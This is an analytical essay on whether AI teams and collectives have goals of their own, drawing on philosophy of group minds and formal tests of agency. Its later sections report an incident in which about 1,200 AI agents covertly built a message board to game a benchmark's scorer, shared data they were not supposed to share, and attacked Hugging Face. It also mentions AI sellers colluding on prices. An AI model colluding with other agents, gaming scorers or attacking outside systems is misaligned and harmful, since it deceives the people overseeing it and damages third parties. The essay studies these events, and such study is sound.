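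Robert Rupert's objection is more of a threat to group-level representations. He argues in *Against Group Cognitive States* that if a group has mental states, those states must help to explain what happens. Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires Sally. Members of a committee voted to make her an offer, somebody sent the letter, and people in the company exchanged messages about it. Once we know all this, an additional intention that belongs to Microsoft itself explains nothing more. Rupert claims only that nobody has yet shown that we need group mental states, not that he has proved them impossible.

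Rupert also considers groups of animals that spread over feeding sites in proportion to the food. If 80% of the food is at one site, about 80% of the animals go there. Each animal's own foraging strategy already explains this pattern, even though the group uses its food efficiently, as if it had solved a problem. Similarly, the robots' responses to the lamps explain how the Lamp team divides between the depots.

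Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, replies that this reasoning would also rule out representations in individual people. When a woman recognizes her mother, her visual system identifies the face and another system produces a feeling of familiarity. People with Capgras syndrome see normally but insist that someone close to them is an impostor, and the most widely accepted explanation is that the feeling no longer accompanies the face. So the thought "that's my mother" depends on smaller systems that already represent things, and on how they combine. Huebner argues that if a complete explanation in terms of the parts made the whole's representation redundant, nobody could represent their mother.

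Rupert has two answers. The first is that explaining a person's thoughts by neurons differs from explaining a group's thoughts by its members' thoughts. We need psychology because it captures patterns that neuroscience would describe only awkwardly. But once we have accepted psychological states in individuals, we shouldn't add more states of the same kind if the existing ones already explain what the group does. The second, about the example of the mother, is that a person's thinking *is* the activity of the component systems, so there is no separate state of the whole person to preserve.

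Huebner's best example of a group that represents something is a navigation team that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied on a US navy ship. Two members measure the directions of landmarks, a third writes the measurements down, and a fourth draws the corresponding lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Huebner argues that only the team as a whole represents the ship's position.

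Blomberg points out that the person who draws the lines can see from the chart where the ship is, but accepts that the crossing lines can be both something one crew member understands and a working part of the whole team's navigation. This makes the team a cognitive system in the same sense as a honeybee colony, which Blomberg considers quite a modest conclusion.

### Which arrangements Huebner's principles allow

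Huebner doesn't want to find minds everywhere. According to Blomberg, *Macrocognition* sets out three principles for when *not* to attribute mental states to a group, and each of them excludes one of the arrangements for the translation team:

- **The group is organized to achieve the goals of a few powerful or intelligent people.** This excludes the team with an orchestrator, if we count the orchestrator as such a person.
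- **The group's behaviour results from simple rules that its members follow.** This excludes the pipeline, as well as the Fixed and Lamp teams.
- **The members have the same kind of ability as the group, and the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs.** This excludes many teams in which every member holds a copy of the goal. Blomberg notes that it also excludes List and Pettit's judges, because each judge can vote on the premises and draw the conclusion alone.

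Wringe, in another review of *Macrocognition*, reports that Huebner denies collective mentality even to the Manhattan Project, on the grounds that it was organized to achieve Oppenheimer's goals. Wringe objects that someone dealing with the project's laboratory at Oak Ridge might still have good reason to treat it as an agent. A customer negotiating with a team that has an orchestrator might likewise have good reason to treat the team as an agent, since the customer may only need to know what it will do. But an engineer who wants to change the team's goal needs to know that the goal is in the orchestrator.

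The shared list could qualify under Huebner's principles, depending on the team that uses it. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialization in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the "specialists" may be one general model with different prompts. If twenty copies of one model work through the list, and any of them could have done the whole job alone, the team may violate the third principle. A team whose members contribute different abilities, like the crew with its chart, would be more likely to satisfy it.

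### Editing the goal of an AI team

Engineers can log an AI team's messages, replace its members and rewrite its files, so they can test where its goal is. Suppose an engineer wipes everything the translation team's members have been told about the current project and leaves only their general instructions. On another occasion, a faulty update causes 20 previously passing tests to fail.

| Where the goal is | After the wipe | After the faulty update |
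|---|---|---|
| In the orchestrator | Work stops until someone repeats the instruction | The orchestrator sends sub-agents to repair the damage |
| In every member | Work stops until someone repeats the instruction | The members repair the damage |
| In the shared list | Work continues | The list shows the failures and members repair the damage |
| Nowhere | Work continues | Nobody repairs the damage |

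Only the team with the shared list both carries on after the wipe and repairs the damage from the faulty update. Both tests are needed because the pipeline also carries on after the wipe, and the teams whose members hold the goal also repair the damage.

Real teams may well combine these arrangements. A language model that reads the list could work out what the project is for and adopt that aim itself. The engineer could check by deleting 100 tests from the list halfway through the job. If members that saw the old list keep trying to fix the deleted tests, they have their own copies of the goal. If they move on to the remaining tests, the list controls what they work on.

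A goal in the members' weights would survive the wipe, so the engineer would also have to study what happens inside the models. One method is to train a *probe*, a small model that estimates some quantity, such as the number of failing tests, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but information can be present without being a goal, as with the lamps in the Lamp team. The engineer would need to alter the internal state and see whether the member then works towards a different outcome.

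When agents are trained together, the relevant state might be spread across several of them, as the record of a swarm's options is spread across its scouts. Probing one agent at a time could then miss it. The engineer would have to look for a pattern in all the agents' activity, change that pattern in several of them at once, and see whether the whole team's behavior changed.

These experiments bear on the dispute between Rupert and Huebner. Engineers can in principle record every computation in an AI team, so they can always explain its behavior completely in terms of its members, the messages and files they use, and the environment. For the team with the shared list, however, that explanation has to include the list. If an engineer deletes 100 tests from the list without changing any member, the team aims for 400 passing tests instead of 500.

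Rupert could accept this and treat the list as a physical object that members use, like the letter to Sally. The disagreement would then be about whose goal the list holds, and the answer may depend on how sophisticated the members are. The robots in the Plan team have no thoughts about parcels. The shared record is the only state in the team that represents 100 parcels an hour, so no member's own goal makes it redundant. Rupert makes a related concession. Most groups' actions consist of actions by people who make their own decisions, but an automated factory might carry out a company's decisions more the way a body carries out a person's.

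A capable language model, by contrast, can read the list, understand its purpose and pursue that purpose without the rest of the team. This makes Rupert's objection much stronger, because the members' own goals may explain everything a separate group goal would. Better models may therefore make AI collectives far more powerful while weakening the case that they have goals of their own.

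## A formal test for treating a group as one agent

The experiments on the translation team require an engineer who can wipe its memory and edit its files. Jørgensen and colleagues turn their behavioural account of collective agency into a test that can be run from outside the group. A group passes if a model that replaces it with a single goal-seeking agent predicts what the group does, even after circumstances change. Because the test is mathematical, we can work out what passing it implies and whether passing depends on the group representing a goal.

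### Variables, mechanisms and best responses

A *causal model* is a set of variables and the rules by which some determine others. For the depots, the variables could be the number of parcels arriving at each depot, the number of robots at depot A, and the number of parcels cleared. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value. The mechanisms here are the usual pattern of 60 and 40 for arrivals, the robots' policy for their positions, and the reward formula for parcels cleared.

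Agents show up in the model through mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that starts on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It gets where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, a mouse that can learn from repeated trials will switch to going left.

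Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if somebody fitted a wider pipe.

Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. A policy is a *best response* if, given all the other mechanisms, no other policy has a higher expected utility. Something is an agent with respect to a utility function if its policy is a best response whatever the other mechanisms are.

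This definition is too broad. If a utility function gives every outcome a score of zero, every policy is a best response, so even the rock is an agent. That description fits any behavior, so it can't be used to predict anything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that also behaves differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

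To count as a non-trivial agent, a team must start reacting differently "given the same inputs". The Lamp team does not, because it always follows the same rule, sending six robots to depot A when A's lamp shows 60 and four when it shows 40. The result of the test also depends on the utility function. A robot whose program changed haphazardly with the arrivals would pass the test for a utility function that is always zero, so the interesting claim is that a team is a non-trivial agent *for parcels cleared*.

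### When one agent can stand in for many

A detailed model of a robot team has ten positions and ten policies. A simpler model has one agent, which chooses how many robots go to depot A. Jørgensen and colleagues count the simpler model as a faithful *abstraction* if two routes always lead to the same prediction:

1. Change something in the detailed model, let all the robots respond, and then count how many are at A.
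2. Translate the change into the simpler model, let the single agent respond, and read off its choice.

In symbols, the condition is

P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y)).

V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. The function τ translates values, for example from ten positions to one count, and ω translates changes to the mechanisms. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simple model corresponds to at least one change to the detailed model.

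A shared reward doesn't guarantee that treating a group as one agent is a faithful abstraction. The two agents that could get stuck on a payoff of 1 instead of 2 have two stable outcomes when modeled separately, but only one when modeled as a single agent. This result depends on how the agents reason. If each picks the option that would turn out best once the other had responded to it, both choose the better option, and the pair counts as one agent.

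Kenton and colleagues' earlier procedure has no such check. It assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same utility, so it merges a human and a robot assistant that share a goal into one agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this is a mistake. The procedure would presumably also merge any ten robots with a shared reward, however badly they coordinated.

### The actor and the critic

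The pair of networks in which an actor follows a critic's predictions shows what the test can do. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. The reward comes with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts

- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0
- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1

and the actor chooses action 1. Now swap the two states' chances of reward. The critic learns to predict 0.74 for action 0 and 0.34 for action 1, and the actor switches to action 0.

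Kenton and colleagues report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a problem with the safety analysis of this kind of system in 2019. When the system was drawn with the critic as the only agent, which is one reasonable way to draw it, the analysis implied that the system had no incentive to influence the state or the reward. In practice it plainly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues suggested also modelling the actor and critic as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is correct. Their simpler model leaves out the critic and has one agent that chooses whichever action has the higher expected reward. Its choice matches the actor's for every combination of probabilities.

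So it is correct to model the pair as maximizing reward, even though neither part does. But the proof covers only changes to the action, the state and the reward, which are the variables in the simpler model. If an engineer freezes the critic so that it always predicts 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the actor will choose action 0 even when action 1 gives more reward. The simpler model can't represent this change, because it contains no critic. An investigator looking for a represented goal would want to make this kind of change, and a pair can pass the test without anyone having tried it.

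### Five countries and 1,000 voters

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, that vote on how much pollution to allow. Each citizen has the utility

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. Citizens differ in a, b and d. The researchers then lower a for some citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculate the new levels of pollution.

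The simpler model replaces each country with one agent that has a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its best response is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

The researchers train a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes to the citizens affect each country's A/B, and they test it on 500 new examples. Their baseline always predicts the pollution that would result if no citizen's preferences had changed.

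The country chooses a level under one of three voting rules. Under *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) voting, citizens report their utility functions, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides for the whole country.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with one agent per country | Change in error |
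|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

VCG's good result is expected because the sum of utilities of this form has the same form. The simpler model is therefore exactly right in theory, and the small remaining error comes from the neural network. Under a random dictator, each dictator has consistent preferences, but the country's preferences change with every draw. Whether the same group of people behaves like an agent can therefore depend on the voting rule.

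The median result is more informative about goals. Whoever runs a VCG vote has to add up the reported utilities and find the level with the highest total, so the country's objective exists somewhere as a calculation. A median vote needs only the middle value. Nobody calculates a utility for the country, yet a model that gives it one still removes nearly nine-tenths of the error. (The simulation is a proof of concept, and it gives citizens and countries utilities of the same convenient form.)

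### Members that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, for ruling out collective agency. A mechanism is *independent* if it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. The proposition has three conditions:

- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The simpler model doesn't merge different values of the inputs to the group's decision.
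- All the members' mechanisms behind that decision are independent.

If these conditions hold, the group is not a non-trivial agent. This follows because a non-trivial agent has to change how it responds to the same inputs, and a group doesn't do that if no member ever changes how it responds to its own inputs.

The inputs must stay distinct. The Lamp team sends six robots to A when A's lamp shows 60 and eight when it shows 80. If a model of the team recorded both readings only as "busy", and readings of 80 became more common, the team's average response to "busy" would rise. The team would then seem to have adapted, although its rule had not changed.

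Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help with safety schemes in which two AI systems debate each other, because the schemes may fail if the debaters secretly work together. But debaters that adjust to each other don't have independent mechanisms, so Proposition 16 couldn't be used to show that they aren't working together.

### The robot teams with and without training

Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss cases like the three robot teams, so the verdicts here are inferences from their definitions.

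In a model that includes training, the engineer changes the arrivals from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60 before training begins. If training succeeds, it produces a Fixed team that sends four robots to A instead of six. The Lamp and Plan teams will also clear all 100 parcels. All three are non-trivial agents for parcels cleared, because their policies are best responses and differ between the two cases. Even the Fixed team passes, although it has no sensors and no target. Kenton and colleagues likewise count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By the same definition, a training procedure together with the policy it produces is also an agent.

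If the policies are frozen, the robots' programs stay the same whatever happens at the depots, so their mechanisms are independent. By Proposition 16, none of the three teams is then a non-trivial agent. This includes the Plan team, which moves robots when it falls short of its target but always reacts in the same way to the same shortfall.

The proof also appears to require that the simpler model keep everything the members respond to, a condition the proposition doesn't state. If a modeller leaves out the lamps, the counts and the hourly moves, and records only where the robots end up under each pattern of arrivals, the frozen Lamp team seems to choose six robots for one pattern and four for the other. Each choice is a best response, so these omissions have turned the team into a non-trivial agent.

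The next table gives the verdicts for four ways of modelling the teams. It includes a version of the Lamp team whose robots walk to the other depot when they find no parcel waiting.

| Model | Fixed | Lamp | Lamp with idle rule | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training included | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Frozen, all inputs included | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
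| Frozen, only final positions, arrivals can swap | Not an agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Frozen, only final positions, lamps can also stick | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |

Only the Plan team has a record of how many parcels it should clear, but no row singles it out. The verdicts depend on whether the team, or the process that made it, keeps choosing what maximizes the number of parcels cleared, so they follow the group-level maximand and not the represented goal. Harsher tests, as in the last row, rule out teams that adapt badly, but not a team that adapts well by following a simple rule.

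The test can also miss a goal that a team does represent. When the engineer changed the Plan team's target to 110, the team left the best split and cleared fewer parcels, so it no longer maximized the number cleared. A utility function that is 1 if the team clears at least 110 parcels and 0 otherwise doesn't help. Ten robots can't clear more than 100, so this utility is always 0 and every policy maximizes it. The target of 110 obviously explains the team's behaviour, but the test can't identify it.

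### Other ways to measure goal-directedness

A pass-or-fail test may be too crude for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score. The score is how much better one can predict what a system does by assuming it pursues a certain utility, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random.

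In their example, a mouse that knows where the cheese is can go towards it or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse actually does is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, since its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

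This score can't distinguish the robot teams under the usual arrivals. A team can place from zero to ten robots at A, and only one of these 11 options is best. By the same formula, a team that always chooses the best option scores ln 11, or about 2.40, for each hour. The Fixed, Lamp and Plan teams all get this score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers behaviour only in the conditions observed, and they suggest that examining a network's internals could be a better way to identify its goals.

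Low performance can also mean that a system is incapable rather than uninterested. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with the ratio

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model is able to build an 18-centimetre tower of blocks, and random choices would give a 14-centimetre one. If the model builds a 17-centimetre tower, it scores 3/4. Everitt and colleagues estimated abilities by testing each part of a task separately. Most of the models they tested, which are now long out of date, didn't make full use of their abilities. When choosing blocks for a tower, for example, they often took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task. On this scale, a team of slow robots could be fully goal-directed. But the experimenter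 supplies the goal, so a high score shows only that the system works hard at a given task. It doesn't show what inside the system represents that task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of a language model moving through grids to a goal square. Probes trained on the internal activity recovered a rough map, including the model's own position and the goal's location, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. When the grids included a key that opened nothing, however, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might have concluded that collecting keys was one of its goals.

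We can sometimes infer internal states from behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent capable enough across a sufficiently general range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, which its internal activity encodes. But this model is closer to the Lamp team's lamps than to the Plan team's target, because it represents how the world works and an agent could use it to pursue many different ends.

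### Can anyone measure a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these methods measures an objective property. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They point out that behaviour rarely identifies one goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also note that adding a second mouse soon makes the calculations unmanageable, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

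Jørgensen and colleagues partly answer the point about several agents. Their framework allows members to respond to one another, and their neural network predicts the outcome of a vote without recalculating every citizen's choice. The dependence on the modeller is harder to avoid, as the table of robot teams shows. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system such as a thermostat has agency depends on the chosen frame of reference.

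The verdicts still aren't arbitrary, because once the modeller has fixed the variables and the changes to consider, it is a matter of fact whether the single-agent model predicts the group correctly. Someone who has to forecast what an AI team will do after its task changes may care mainly about that fact.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful that goals can be found by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realize the same goal in so many ways that there may be no common feature to find. They also cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

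The mouse research is a good reason not to assume that every successful maximizer has a represented goal. The experiment with networks is weaker evidence, because it tested whether one classifier could read goals from the raw weights of many different networks, whereas an engineer usually needs to find out how one particular system works. Two Plan teams might store their targets in different places and formats, and a classifier trained on many such teams might never learn to find them. The engineer could still find the target number in one team, change it, and watch the robots pursue a different total. The Lamp team with the idle rule passes the same behavioural tests but would have no such number to change.

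## What recent AI collectives show

In July 2026, a collective formed among AI agents at OpenAI. It was far larger than the robot teams, and nobody had designed it as a team. The agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could look for goals in their writing as well as their actions.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can break into software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.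 (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.)

The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Many tasks in the test seem to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so a general way to fool the scorer (the program that marked the answers) would help hundreds of agents at once.

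The agents soon divided the work. The founder of the board handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], the investigators' name for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

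The agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and shared files had owners. When one owner stopped responding and its file disappeared, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown for objections, and restored the file when none came. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent asked its peers to approve or veto its plan to email a stranger for access to data, and dropped the plan when one of them vetoed it. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead.

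Some agents risked their own tasks to gain information for the others, running experiments that could crash their run or end it early but might reveal how the scorer worked. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to join an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise. KAM1196A was reluctant to lose its remaining budget, but it wrote that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and it apparently decided to do so.

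### For themselves or for the collective?

KAM1196A seems to have had a collective-regarding goal, since it gave the group's good as a reason to risk its own task. No developer had told it to help the others. But there are at least two other explanations for what agents like this one did.

They may have been helping themselves. The investigators had AI models tag the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during the peak hour. An agent could have several tags, and six of the seven were:

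| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers, so at least 18 agents wanted both. The wish to help therefore rarely appeared without a motive that could also serve the agent's own task. But the most common tag, wanting information about the scorer, doesn't show whether an agent wanted the information for itself, for the other agents, or for both.

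The risky experiments are better evidence, because an agent whose run had ended could no longer use the results. One agent noted that its findings would be "not useful to us, but shared pool", and set up the experiment anyway. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen their answer in a way they expected the scorer to punish and thought they would probably fail whatever they did. One with a very large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

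Suppose an experiment would eliminate an agent's remaining 2% chance of passing but raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. The others would gain one pass in total, on average, so the agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass more than 2% as much as its own. If it still had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another agent's pass more than 50% as much as its own. The sacrifices of agents that expected to fail are therefore compatible with quite weak concern for the group.

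Agents with more to lose sometimes put themselves first. Agent 49903 came up with one of the experiments, and several others tried it. But when 49903 was about to submit its own answer, it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit and cancelled its version. The investigators also found that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, but didn't notice agents leaving the shared work to others. A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" after seeing what the others were doing.

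The agents may also have been following orders. An agent that carries out an assignment because it was told to has a goal, but that goal needn't concern the good of the group. KAM1196A's word "obey" fits this explanation at least as well as it fits concern for others. The agent that added its findings to the "shared pool" is a clearer case of a collective-regarding goal, because its stated reason was that the others could use them.

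The agents' actual rewards explain little of their behavior here. Most of them already had an answer that would have earned full marks, but they kept working, often for days, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the extra work could not raise their scores. Like the Plan team after someone changed its target to 110, the agents worked towards a different outcome from the one the reward rule counted. This is good evidence that they represented what they were trying to achieve, and that the representation was wrong.

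### How OpenAI had trained the agents

ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, so the test did not give the agents a group-level maximand, but earlier training might have. If OpenAI trained the agents on a shared reward, as Jha and colleagues trained their teams, the members' concern for the collective may be a typical result of such training. If each agent was only ever trained on its own reward, the concern arose without a group-level maximand.

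OpenAI gives part of the answer in its technical report on the incident. The company trains its most capable models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that agents had written during training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised ways to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run for the main model in the incident, serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more common. An earlier message board also existed while OpenAI was training that model. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from exercises with the official tool, in which working with other agents helps.

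But OpenAI doesn't state whether the agents in those exercises shared a reward, which affects what training reinforces. Suppose agent 1 asks for a missing file, agent 2 uses some of its budget to find it, and agent 1 then succeeds. Training reinforces the asking either way, but it reinforces the answering only if both agents get credit for the success, as in *s³*. Agents on the board answered one another freely, and the investigators found few explicit trades. That is weak evidence of a shared reward at some stage, but the agents could also have learned to answer requests from human writing or from training to be helpful to users.

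In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson puts more weight on obedience. Anderson suggests that training in which an orchestrator directs sub-agents could teach agents to defer to other agents in general. One of OpenAI's researchers likewise told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain the behaviour, but the investigators had agreed not to study the cause. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs. If Anthropic had not used similar training, such training would be a less likely cause of the behaviour.

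### Can written reasoning show what an agent wants?

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from text they wrote before acting. The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on AI models to read most of the material.

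Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. Some of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. The investigators did not have time to check the tags for the 100 agents in detail. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The number 21 is therefore best taken as a rough indication that some agents expressed a wish to help.

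Even a perfect reading would establish only what the agents wrote. In *The Hermon Moment* (2026), Grinbaum treats the written reasoning as a record of the reasons the agents gave, without assuming that those reasons caused their behaviour. Grinbaum cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Words such as "commitment", "veto" and "sacrifice" also come from human writing, so a model might produce a sentence about honouring a promise because people in similar situations write such sentences.

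The written reasoning is still better evidence than an explanation an agent gives afterwards. A language model's next words depend on the words it has already written, so a sentence about the collective can affect what the agent does next. The agents' actions also often matched their reasoning, as when one accepted a veto and sent no email. But a match doesn't prove that the sentence caused the action, because whatever led the agent to write the sentence might have led it to act the same way without it.

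An experiment could distinguish concern for the group from obedience. Researchers could restart an agent like KAM1196A many times from the moment before its decision. In half the runs, they would add a message showing that the other agents already had the information. An agent that wants to help the others would lose its reason for the sacrifice, but an agent that merely obeys would still go ahead if the coordinator told it to. They could also delete the sentence about obeying the collective and see whether the agent's choice changed. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model, so researchers would probably have to use a similar one.

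### Grinbaum's "Board"

Suppose that many members did have collective-regarding goals. The collective might still have no goal of its own. Grinbaum uses "the Board", with a capital letter, for the social order that the agents created, as distinct from the message board on which they created it. Grinbaum gives four reasons for treating the Board as something over and above the agents:

- Nobody set it up as an agent. It emerged from the members' messages.
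- Its projects and rules outlasted individual members.
- It was one body with different roles in it, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters.
- Members treated its rules and requests as reasons to act.

Grinbaum writes that these features amount to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The claim that they are more than aggregation is easy to defend, because a HOLD could serve as an instruction to wait and an average of 1,200 agents' opinions can't. To explain why an agent waited, an investigator has to know about the HOLD and the convention that gave it force. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which consist entirely of what people do but still constrain each person in them.

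List and Pettit's conditions for group agency help to explain the first half. The Board had states that represented the world, because the messages recorded what agents had tried and found, and it could act through its members. The difficulty is the remaining condition, that a group agent has states that encode how it would like things to be.

Nobody has identified a message that set the aim of the whole collective, the way the shared list of tests did for the translation team. The assignments on the message board are the obvious candidates, but most of them told particular agents what to do next. If someone had deleted one assignment, a few agents would presumably have done something else while the rest carried on.

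OpenAI carried out a rough version of this test by accident. Agents had built an earlier message board during training and previous test runs, and OpenAI erased it on July 6 when it repaired the system on which they had built it. New runs began on July 7, and by the next day agents had built another board. The record was gone and the agents were new, but the habit of cooperating reappeared. This suggests that the habit came from the models' weights and the impossible tasks, and not from anything stored on the board. (The test was not a clean one, because the new agents faced the same kinds of task as the old ones.)

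The end of the attack supports the same conclusion. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI models had classified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators could not determine why the agents stopped. Activity then fell sharply, although the messages were still there. If a stored goal had been driving the collective, new members could have picked it up, as new members of the translation team pick up failing tests. But interest might also have faded because the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer.

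The Board also had no unified procedure for making decisions, and its membership kept changing, as Grinbaum notes. List and Pettit's judges decide by voting, but on the Board an agent could treat silence as consent, a coordinator could issue a GO, and another group could ignore both. One agent complained that others had disregarded its team's requests to pause, OpenAI reports. OpenAI also observes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and in Okasha's terms it had only partial unity of purpose.

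A defender of group agency could reply that "the collective was trying to beat the scorer" still predicts what happened well. When the attack began to look promising, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. But the agents' own goals also predict this, and more simply. Nearly all the agents in the tagged sample wanted information about the scorer and thought Hugging Face might have it. As Rupert would point out, once we know this and what messages the agents read, a separate goal belonging to the Board explains nothing more.

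### Sellers that collude without a common goal

Controlled experiments make it easier to tell which explanation is right, because the researchers choose each agent's goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups of agents running on versions of its model Claude.

In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

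A group like this can look as if it has the goal of maximizing joint profit. Suppose that three sellers pay 10 for each item, and that 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15, each sells 30 items and earns 150 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14 takes all 90 customers and earns 360 that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, it earns nothing after that. Three rounds at 15 earn a seller 450, so a seller that cares only about its own profit has a good reason to keep its price up, and no seller needs to represent the joint profit.

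Another Anthropic experiment counts against the idea that these agents generally tend to pursue the good of their group. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, but all do worse if everyone does. Although they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, and their rewards collapsed.

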